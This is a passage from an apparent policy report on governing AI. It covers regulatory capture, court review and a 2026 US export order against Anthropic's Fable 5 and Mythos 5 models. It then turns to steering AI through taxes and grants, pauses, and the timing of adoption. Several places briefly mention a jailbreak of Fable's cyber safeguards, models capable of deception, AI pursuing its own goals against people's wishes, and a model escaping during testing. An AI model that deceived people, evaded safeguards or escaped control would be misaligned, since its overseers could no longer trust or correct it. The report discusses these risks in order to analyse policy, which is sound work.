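The public tends to lose this contest because its losses are spread thinly. A favour that costs Americans $1 billion costs each of them about $3, which is too little to justify attending a hearing. The company that receives the billion can afford excellent lawyers. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

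Companies have more to gain from lobbying a regulator that can direct their industry than one that can only impose safeguards. Suppose that lobbying raises a company's chance of a favourable decision by ten percentage points. If the decision is whether to delay one product, which would cost the company $100 million, the lobbying is worth up to $10 million. If the decision is which kind of AI receives $10 billion in public support, it is worth up to $1 billion. The company would also have reason to keep lobbying after it won, since the regulator could reverse its decision.

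But companies can capture a narrow regulator too. Some of Stigler's own evidence came from occupational licensing, which governments usually defend as protection for the public. Large companies may also welcome expensive safety tests that smaller rivals can't afford.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects to proposals from Amodei and Hassabis to test AI models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long delays, an advantage for China and "pure regulatory capture". The proposals are mainly about testing for dangers, so if he is right, confining a regulator to safeguards won't keep the industry from capturing it.

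Stigler's theory also overstates how certain capture is. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence and that it varies in degree. A narrow mandate should help prevent capture by giving companies less to gain from it, but rules about lobbying and about officials who leave for industry jobs may matter just as much.

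### What a court can check

If a law lets a regulator stop AI models that could help someone kill more than 50 people, a judge can check whether the evidence supports the regulator's finding that a model is that dangerous. A judge has much less basis for reviewing decisions made under a law that tells the regulator to favour AI that benefits society. Whether vaccines matter more than cheaper films is a question of values, and in a democracy, people whom voters can remove should answer it.

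American constitutional law contains a weak version of this argument. When Congress gives an agency the power to make rules, it has to give the agency some principle to follow. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, which trade groups often wrote. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld the EPA's power to set air standards because the law tied them to what public health required.

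But the Court has also accepted very vague instructions from Congress. In 1943 it let the Federal Communications Commission regulate radio networks in the "public interest", and it hasn't struck down a federal law for giving an agency too much discretion since the 1930s. Congress could probably give an AI regulator a mandate to direct how AI develops if it said so clearly, as *West Virginia v. EPA* requires for decisions of great economic importance.

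Harm standards are also harder for courts to review than they seem. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Nearly every decision about a frontier model requires such predictions. Nozick's question of how small a risk is small enough also depends partly on values.

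An elected legislature can also set the goal itself and leave an agency to pursue it. If Congress voted to spend $5 billion on AI for vaccines, officials would be steering AI, but voters would know whom to blame. The accountability argument is therefore stronger against a regulator that picks its own goals than against public direction of AI in general.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

Officials can also use power over a technology to punish a company they dislike. In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins raises this worry about the Cabinet-level AI agency that Sanders and Casar propose. He takes the dangers of AI seriously and grants that a national regulator would spare companies 50 different sets of rules. But he fears the agency would favour politically connected companies, and that one mistake or abuse in Washington would affect the whole country at once.

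The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is some evidence for this worry. On 9 June, the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

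The two sides describe the reason differently. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

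The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down, Fortune reports. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces the dispute to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Reece (2026), a blogger, reports that Sacks denied the earlier dispute was the motive for the order, but suspects that mutual mistrust played some part.

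The order didn't last long. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

This quick ending fits Sacks's account. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) also reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, which fits the account too. Unlike Anthropic, though, OpenAI did not receive an order. The public evidence doesn't prove retaliation, and the government published no standard that outsiders could use to check for it.

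The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful whether someone who types a question into a model has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the company's computers. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

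Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department relied on, whether other public models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A good statute would have settled those last two points in advance.

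All this only partly supports a safeguard mandate, because export control is already a security power. The department had no authority to choose what AI is for, but it could still take a product away from every customer in the world within hours. Precise definitions, written findings and quick hearings would have protected Anthropic better than a narrow statement of purpose. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Anthropic could have used its tests of other models to argue that the help Fable provided was already publicly available. The company's statement asked for a transparent process set out in law.

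A mandate to direct AI development would still have made things worse. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, computing power for testing and research, and staff to work on shared government priorities. Anthropic says these commitments partly reflect earlier cooperation, but a company whose newest product is off the market has little bargaining power. An official who could also set its research goals could have asked for more.

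### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it is published. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how this would affect licensing AI models before release and keeping dangerous AI research secret, two policies they call sound.

They expect licensing to survive a free-speech challenge. They think courts will probably not treat a model's weights as speech, though courts may protect its algorithms. If a court found that licensing restricted speech, the government could defend it as an administrative prior restraint, which is legal with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and required a judge to review the decision promptly.

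Courts have considered before whether software is speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program abroad. A federal trial court held that his code was speech, and an appeals panel largely agreed about source code, which people can read. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Mark and Scher therefore treat the question as open.

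If courts do treat releasing a model as speech, a safeguard mandate would be much easier to defend than a directive one. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit. The city could refuse permits on grounds as broad as public welfare, morals and convenience, but the Court required narrow, objective and definite standards. A licence that depended on tests of whether a model helps people make weapons might meet that requirement, but one that depended on the model's benefit to society probably wouldn't.

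Secrecy is harder to justify. Mark and Scher think courts would presume that a law classifying AI research was unconstitutional, and would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information even when private citizens work it out themselves. In 1979, a judge relied on that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

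The First Amendment can restrict a safeguard more than it restricts direction. Classifying research to keep it from terrorists is a safeguard that might well fail in court, while the First Amendment hardly restricts paying scientists to work on vaccines, which is a form of direction. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let a public funder consider standards of decency when choosing which artists to support, although the government couldn't have banned the art it declined to fund.

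## What is the case for steering AI towards some uses over others?

The US Constitution gives the government wide freedom to choose which kinds of research to fund, but that doesn't make it wise to steer AI this way. The main argument for steering is economic. Even if everything companies sell is safe, they can invent the wrong things and leave society worse off than it could have been.

Suppose a software company can build one of two AI products for hospitals. One answers patients' calls, replacing receptionists, and would earn $12 million. The other warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. It would earn only $10 million because rivals would soon copy it, but the copies would help patients in hospitals the company never reaches. The company builds the phone system. A safety inspector would have no reason to object, even though the public would probably have gained more from the warning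 system.

One such choice may not matter much on its own, but research builds on earlier research, so each choice affects which products are worth developing next. The theory of **directed technical change** explains why research goes to one kind of technology rather than another.

### How an early lead grows

The best-known version of the theory is about climate policy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as solar and coal power. In each period, researchers choose whether to improve the machines used to make the clean input or the dirty one. A researcher who succeeds makes an existing machine better by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period.

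Researchers go where they expect the most profit. If *c* stands for clean and *d* for dirty, the ratio of expected profits is

*Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)*.

Here *α* is roughly the share of income that goes to machines. The table defines the other terms and gives a made-up example in which clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors.

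| Term | What it measures | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ηc/ηd* | How likely clean research is to succeed, compared with dirty research | 1 |
| *(pc/pd)^(1/(1−α))* | The price effect: the backward sector's input is scarcer and sells for more | 2 |
| *Lc/Ld* | The market size effect: a sector with more workers buys more machines | 1/4 |
| *Ac/Ad* | The quality of the machines that researchers start from | 1/2 |

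Multiplying the four values gives 1/4, so clean research earns a quarter as much as dirty research and every researcher works on dirty machines. If those machines improve by 10% a period, clean research will earn only about a tenth as much as dirty research after five periods, even if nobody does anything wrong.

The example assumes that *α* is one-third and that buyers switch easily between the inputs. The elasticity of substitution is 4, so a 1% rise in the relative price of clean power reduces its use relative to dirty power by about 4%. Easy switching makes the lead grow, because the backward sector can charge more but loses so many customers that improving its machines doesn't pay. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, with an elasticity below 1, researchers would work on the backward sector until it caught up.

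A government could redirect researchers by making clean research at least four times as profitable. Clean machines would then improve by 10% a period and overtake dirty ones after eight periods, and the government could then stop paying. If it waited five periods, it would have to raise the profits from clean research more than tenfold, and clean machines would need 13 periods to catch up.

There is some evidence that incentives such as prices change what people invent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of patents from 1970 to 1994, which found that energy prices affected how many energy-saving inventions people patented. Another study found that manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices rose. These studies are weaker evidence that an early lead lasts for decades unless the government steps in.

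Even a helpful technology can draw research away from a better one. *Climate Change Directed Innovation and Energy Transition*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, models a boom in natural gas. In the model, the boom reduces emissions at first because gas replaces coal. But it also discourages research on clean energy, which delays the move to zero carbon and can even prevent it permanently.

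### Why not just tax the harm?

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government trying to shift research from dirty to clean technology does better to combine a pollution tax with a subsidy for clean research than to rely on a larger tax alone. The tax makes dirty research less profitable and makes producers take account of the damage they do now, while the subsidy makes up for the fact that researchers aren't paid for helping later researchers who build on their work.

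A tax that has to do both jobs must be much higher, so it reduces production more than current pollution justifies. In one of their simulations, the tax had to start 40 times higher without the subsidy. Relying on the tax alone cost the equivalent of 1% to 3% of consumption, depending on how easily buyers could switch and how much weight the government gave to the future.

The size of this benefit depends partly on how long patents last. *Induced Effect of Environmental Regulation on Green Innovation* mentions later work that found research subsidies do less than carbon taxes under an assumption of "long validity", apparently of patents. Acemoglu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2012 that even a permanent patent wouldn't pay an inventor for everything others learn from her. That is a good reason to keep some subsidy, though a smaller subsidy than their model suggests, since it assumes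 patents last only one period.

The result is relevant to safety regulators because a safety rule works more like the tax. It can make a harmful product less profitable, which will move some research elsewhere. But a regulator who made the rule stricter than safety required, just to redirect research, would be using one rule both to prevent harm and to steer research. A grant could redirect the research without burdening products that people already use safely.

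### Replacing workers or assisting them

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) explains that Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the climate model, distinguishes AI that takes over people's tasks from AI that makes people better at their tasks or creates new tasks for them. Acemoglu thinks developers have put too much effort into replacing workers. He is especially worried about "so-so automation", which is good enough for employers to adopt but does little for productivity.

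An employer can profit from replacing a worker with software even when society as a whole loses. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, software can do her job for $28, and her next-best job pays $20. The employer saves $2 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10. If her pay in the new job reflects what she produces there, society loses $8 an hour.

The example works only because her old job paid more than she could earn elsewhere. In a perfectly competitive labour market, she could find another job at about $30, and the employer's saving would be a real gain to society. But many employers pay above the going rate to keep workers or encourage them to work hard. Stiglitz (2014), in *Unemployment and Innovation*, modelled imperfect markets in which companies do too much research into saving labour and unemployment is too high. Anton Korinek, another economist, adds that losing a job is a temporary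 pain if a better job replaces it, but the greater worry is that the new jobs will be worse.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) judge whether an invention is good for workers by whether it makes labour more valuable, how well paid the affected workers are, and how large a share labour has in producing the goods involved. An earlier version (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) gives the example of intelligent assistants that make human workers more productive.

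Steering is also more valuable when the safety net works badly. If a government could cheaply compensate everyone who lost out, it might do better to let companies develop the most productive technology and then redistribute the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first, then fall beyond a threshold, where the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Any further steering then aims increasingly to improve people's lives rather than their productivity.

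This suggests that promoting worker-assisting AI is a policy for a transition, which could be short if AI keeps improving quickly. It would be a mistake to build a permanent agency to keep people useful to employers if AI eventually does most jobs better than people do.

Automation can also slow itself down, an effect with no close equivalent for pollution. If machines replace many workers, wages may fall, which makes people cheaper to hire and further automation less profitable. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo included this effect in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). It may limit job losses, but it works through lower wages, which also hurt workers.

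### The tax on hiring people

Governments already influence whether firms use people or machines through taxes. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective US tax rate on labour in the 2010s was at least 25.5%, compared with about 10% on equipment and software. The 2017 tax reform lowered the rate on equipment and software to about 5%.

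Taxing labour more heavily than machines can distort an employer's choice between them. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $110. If a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines are simply added to these costs, the employer pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine. The employer buys the machine, although it uses up more of society's resources.

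Tax law has changed since those estimates. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full price of new equipment immediately, then reduced the immediate deduction to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment bought after 19 January of that year. It also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research costs, including software development. The gap between taxes on labour and equipment therefore probably narrowed for two years and then widened again.

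The tax deduction for equipment affects AI less directly than factory robots. An employer who subscribes to an AI service buys no equipment, but the company that owns the data centre gets the deduction and may pass on some of the saving. Removing this tax advantage would be a very mild form of steering, since officials wouldn't have to decide which AI products are good for workers.

### Mazzucato's case for shaping markets

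In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments create and shape markets as well as fix them, often by taking risks that private investors avoid. She objects to the way economists usually discuss externalities, which starts with the market and brings in government only to repair it. Her best-known example is the iPhone. Publicly funded research contributed to the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri, but Apple kept most of the profit.

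In *Mission Economy* (2021), Mazzucato proposes that governments set ambitious goals, as the United States did with the Moon landing, and let many organisations try different ways of reaching them. She also wants the public to share in the financial rewards. A government that followed her advice on AI might promise to halve the time nurses spend on paperwork, then fund several competing approaches.

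The iPhone is better evidence that public research is useful than that officials can foresee which technologies will matter. The people who funded the early internet weren't trying to make a phone, and the example leaves out the public projects that came to nothing. The Moon landing also had a clear end point, whereas nobody could tell when a mission like "AI for the public good" had succeeded.

Some governments already go beyond funding and help build AI models themselves. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for more of this "public AI", meaning publicly funded models and computing that anyone can use and that accountable institutions run. Most successful language models focus on English and a few other widely used languages, so a Swedish team built GPT-SW3 for the Nordic languages. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine the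 inner workings of open models without owning expensive computers.

This is public development on the scale of powers, and it steers AI mainly by serving people whom companies neglect. Tan and colleagues argue that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues have an interest in public development, since Tan works for the Public AI Network, but they describe the models from these efforts as still unremarkable compared with leading open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

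### Does risk regulation take adoption for granted?

The usual alternative to steering is to let companies develop what they like and regulate the risks. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski criticises this approach in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). As *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument, laws that try to anticipate a technology's harms look neutral but assume that people will adopt the technology despite those harms. Such laws may also overlook harms that are hard to measure or that fall on marginalised groups.

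A regulator that only guards against harm might test whether an AI tutor gives pupils false information or leaks their data, but it would have no reason to ask whether the school should have hired another teacher instead.

The school can still ask whether it should use the tutor, and decide not to buy it. Kaminski's criticism is much stronger when the people affected aren't the buyers. A job applicant can't decline the employer's hiring software, and a regulator that only checks the software for bias will not ask whether the employer should use it at all.

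Migineishvili and colleagues looked for this attitude in American state policy. They searched all 50 states for official AI committees, found 31, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. For each of nine areas, such as health and education, they gave a report 0 points if it didn't mention AI's benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly, and 2 if it discussed them in substance. They scored risks the same way.

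The reports discussed benefits more fully than risks. In government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17. None of the reports mentioned risks to agriculture. Fifteen of the committees gave responsible governance as a motive, 11 gave economic growth and 10 gave improving government services.

The researchers also compared the reports with a repository of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes appeared in 48% of the documents but in none of the reports. Only 13% or 16% of the reports (the paper gives both figures) mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. But 44% of the reports mentioned greater inequality or worse jobs, slightly more than the 41% of documents that did.

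Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports treated AI as unavoidable and hardly discussed slowing or refusing its adoption. Some committees drew heavily on industry input. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups.

This supports Kaminski's criticism, with some qualifications. The researchers chose the repository because it lists risks, so it would naturally mention more of them than a general policy report. They also studied reports rather than laws, and a committee on state government has less reason than an AI researcher to discuss rogue AI. Still, many of these states are already steering AI towards wider adoption. They could at least say so openly and compare that direction with others.

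### Three ways that steering could fail

Governments may choose badly, partly because the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build specialised computers for AI. It produced working machines that drew conclusions from logical rules, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary computers improved so quickly. American investors made a similar mistake with specialised AI computers in the 1980s, but they lost their own money, and other investors were free to back something else.

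Public AI has already had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tan and colleagues explain that European countries split their limited public computing power among models for different languages, so no single project had enough to build a frontier model.

Mazzucato answers that public investments should be judged as a whole, not only by the failures. The US Department of Energy backed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, but it also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early. Mazzucato argues that the government should have taken a share in Tesla's success to help cover the loss on Solyndra. That is fair, though it gives a public funder a financial interest in the companies it backs.

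The risk that a government will choose badly also depends on the method it uses. It needs to know very little about AI to tax workers and equipment more equally. It needs to know more to offer a prize for reducing nurses' paperwork, and much more to choose the design that will do it. The risk is a strong objection to a detailed national plan for AI, but a weak one to removing an existing tax distortion.

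Favoured companies will also lobby to keep their support. In the earlier numerical example, the government could stop subsidising clean research after eight periods, but by then the clean companies would be larger and better able to defend the subsidy. Something like this happened with ethanol, a fuel made mostly from maize in the United States. Congress gave it a tax break in 1978, which lasted in various forms until the end of 2011. By then, another law required refiners to use ethanol anyway.

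AI would make this harder to prevent because companies can claim that nearly any product assists workers, and they would do so if it earned them a tax break. Giving the tax break a fixed end date and a measurable goal would help, but Congress can extend the date. However, companies also lobby for the tax breaks that favour equipment, so refusing to steer AI doesn't prevent lobbying.

The hardest problem with steering AI is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model can help a lawyer draft a contract or let her firm do without her. Even a product that clearly assists people can reduce the number of jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service workers by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices. At that average, a company with 100 such workers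 could handle the same number of calls with 87. Whether it keeps all 100 depends on how many more calls it gets, which the developer doesn't control.

General-purpose models also weaken the comparison with clean and dirty energy. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that better fossil-fuel technology doesn't directly improve renewable energy, though they think their main results could hold even with some sharing between the two. A better general-purpose model may improve assistants and replacements equally. If it does, *Ac/Ad* in the formula would stay the same, so funding the model wouldn't favour either use. An early lead in one use would also be less likely to lock out the other, which makes steering less urgent.

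Steering AI is more realistic closer to the final product. A government can pay for a system that warns nurses about patients whose condition is getting worse, collect the medical data it needs and test whether patients do better. It can also support specialised models with narrower uses, such as the protein designer from the start of this report. It has much less influence over what people do with a general-purpose model.

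### Who should hold which instrument?

Most of these measures don't need a safety regulator's powers. The table shows who could use each one and what they would need to know.

| Instrument | Who could use it | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on labour and equipment | The legislature and the tax authority | How taxes change the cost of hiring people and buying machines |
| Grants, prizes and cheap computing | A research funder | Which problems companies neglect |
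| Contracts for AI in schools, hospitals and offices | The public body that will use it | What its staff and the public need |
| Public models | A public laboratory | What private models do badly, and how to build something better |
| Conditions for safe release | A safety regulator | Whether a product causes a harm that the law names |

Taxes are the clearest example of something the regulator should leave to others. A tax on labour affects every employer, whether or not they use AI, so a legislature should be responsible for it. Officials can also cut that tax without deciding what counts as a robot, whereas a special tax on automation would need a definition that companies would have good reason to dispute.

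A research funder can back several approaches and stop paying for those that fail. It doesn't also have to judge whether its favourites are safe. The regulator's test results could still help the funder. For instance, if many hospital products fail for the same reason, that problem is a good subject for a grant.

Public buyers may be best placed to favour AI that assists people, because they can see how it affects the work. A hospital could buy a system that warns nurses, try it on two wards and ask the nurses whether it helps. The contract could also require that a nurse make the final decision. If the hospital chooses badly, other hospitals can still buy something else, which they couldn't do if a regulator imposed the same choice through its licences.

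## Is slowing or banning a kind of AI a safeguard or a direction?

A government that stops companies from building a kind of AI chooses for every hospital at once, whereas a hospital that buys the wrong AI system can replace it. Politicians use "pause", "ban" and "slowdown" almost interchangeably, though they are three different measures.

| Measure | Aim test | Path test | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
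| A pause until developers meet a stated safety condition | Prevents a named harm, if the condition concerns that harm | Closes a path until somebody meets the condition | Safeguard |
| A permanent ban on a kind of system | Prevents harm, if the law defines the system by its danger | Closes one path and leaves the others open | Safeguard, unless the definition also covers harmless systems |
| A slowdown that gives society time to adapt | Brings about a speed of change that the state prefers | Leaves every path open, but at a lower speed | Direction |

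Much depends on what would end the slowdown or ban. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill against new data centres, quotes two appeals. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A company could have waited six months without making anything safer. Later, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which generally means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

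The demand for scientific agreement fits a safeguard mandate, but the demand for public buy-in goes beyond it. Voters might refuse a machine that every scientist considered safe, much as Norwegian officials might refuse a harmless crop that society doesn't need. Voters may have good reasons to refuse, but a safety regulator has no special skill in judging those reasons.

Suppose Congress let each company release only one new frontier model a year so that workers had time to retrain. The limit would apply even if officials found nothing wrong with any model. Congress could name sudden mass unemployment as the harm, and the rule would then pass the aim test, at least on paper. But someone would still have to decide how much change a society should accept in a year, which can't be determined by laboratory tests.

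### Too early to know, too late to change

All these measures would do the most good before a technology has spread, which is also when people know least about it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

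One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars polluted the air, they had built cities around them.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He therefore favoured technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to fix. By that standard, it is better for a company to keep its model on its own servers than to publish the weights.

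The dilemma also affects when to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If he is right, there is a period when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study these dangers and can still be held back, but nobody knows how long that period will last.

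### Changing the order of inventions

A government might also change the order in which technologies arrive, without stopping any of them for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) as **differential technological development**, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that if science continues, people will eventually invent nearly everything that can be invented. A permanent ban would then be hard to sustain, but the order would still matter. For example, a vaccine saves far more people if it arrives a year before a new virus than a year after.

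Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish several kinds of protective technology, which the protein-design company from the start of this report can illustrate:

- **Safety technologies** make the risky technology itself less likely to do harm. Software that screens users' requests is an example.
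- **Defensive technologies** limit the damage from misuse, as a vaccine would.
- **Substitutes** offer similar benefits at less risk. The company might train a model that is good at designing enzymes but knows nothing about human viruses.

Paying for any of these means supporting chosen lines of work, and the previous section gave reasons to leave research subsidies to a funder. Holding back the risky model can be a safeguard if the delay ends once the protection is ready.

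Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses mostly on protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his version "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. He argues, partly on political grounds, that where defence is easy, people can look after themselves and don't need a powerful authority to decide who is dangerous.

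In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), even Buterin suggested that if milder measures such as legal liability weren't enough, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

All versions of this idea are hard to apply because many technologies serve both attack and defence. An AI model that finds security flaws is equally useful to the company that wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. Researchers who learn how a virus escapes vaccines could design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. An official who funds "defence" may therefore help attackers too, and early in a technology's development she may not be able to tell which side will gain more.

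Some technologies favour defenders much more, though. An air filter, for example, is hard to use to hurt anyone. For technologies that attackers can also use, it can help to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A head start of a few weeks helps a lot when the defence is a software update. It helps much less against a new virus, because few countries could develop, make and distribute a vaccine in that time.

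### When it pays to wait and learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models the benefits of waiting. In the model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and could be useful in many sectors of the economy, but nobody knows at the start whether it is dangerous.

If the technology is dangerous, a disaster happens at an unpredictable time and harms the sectors using it. Some of them can't go back to the old technology afterwards, so part of the damage is irreversible. A more powerful technology does more damage. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

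A simplified example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be best. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing its disaster in any given year. Using it earns a sector $10 million a year, but a disaster would cost that sector $150 million. If *p* is the chance that the technology is dangerous and *s* is the chance that a dangerous one causes its disaster within a year, then after a year without a disaster *p* falls to

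*p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)*.

| Year, if no disaster has happened yet | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Expected loss from using it that year | Gain from using it that year | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | $15 million | $10 million | Wait |
| 2 | 11.1% | $8.3 million | $10 million | Use it |
| 3 | 5.9% | $4.4 million | $10 million | Use it |

A sector where the disaster would cost only $60 million should start in the first year, because its expected loss is $6 million. Different sectors should therefore start at different times. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path for the whole economy is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

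Firms adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. If companies in the example bore only a third of the $150 million, their own expected loss in the first year would be $5 million, so they would start immediately. A tax on using the technology would slow them down. But Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rule for every sector is generally not enough, because the right delay depends on how much damage each sector could do.

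They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A sector that gets stuck with a dangerous technology suffers more if the technology keeps getting stronger. If faster progress raised the loss in the example from $150 million to $200 million, the sector should wait two years instead of one.

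The chance of disaster is an assumption, so none of this shows that AI is dangerous. If the chance were 5% in the example instead of 20%, the sector should start at once. The main model also assumes that people learn just because time passes. If they learn about AI's dangers mostly by using it, they would learn little during a general delay, and small trials would be better.

The model is also about adoption, and it assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anybody uses it. It includes no rival country. It therefore supports caution about putting AI into hospitals or power grids much more directly than it supports slowing the training of new AI models. Slow adoption would not protect against an AI model that escaped while its developer was still testing it.

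### A letter from inside the companies

The main American proposals of 2026 concern development. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories believed that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for **pacing**, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development.

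The signatories of this request wanted the option of slowing automated AI research later, but they didn't propose who would decide to use it or what would end the slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped to attract signatures. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

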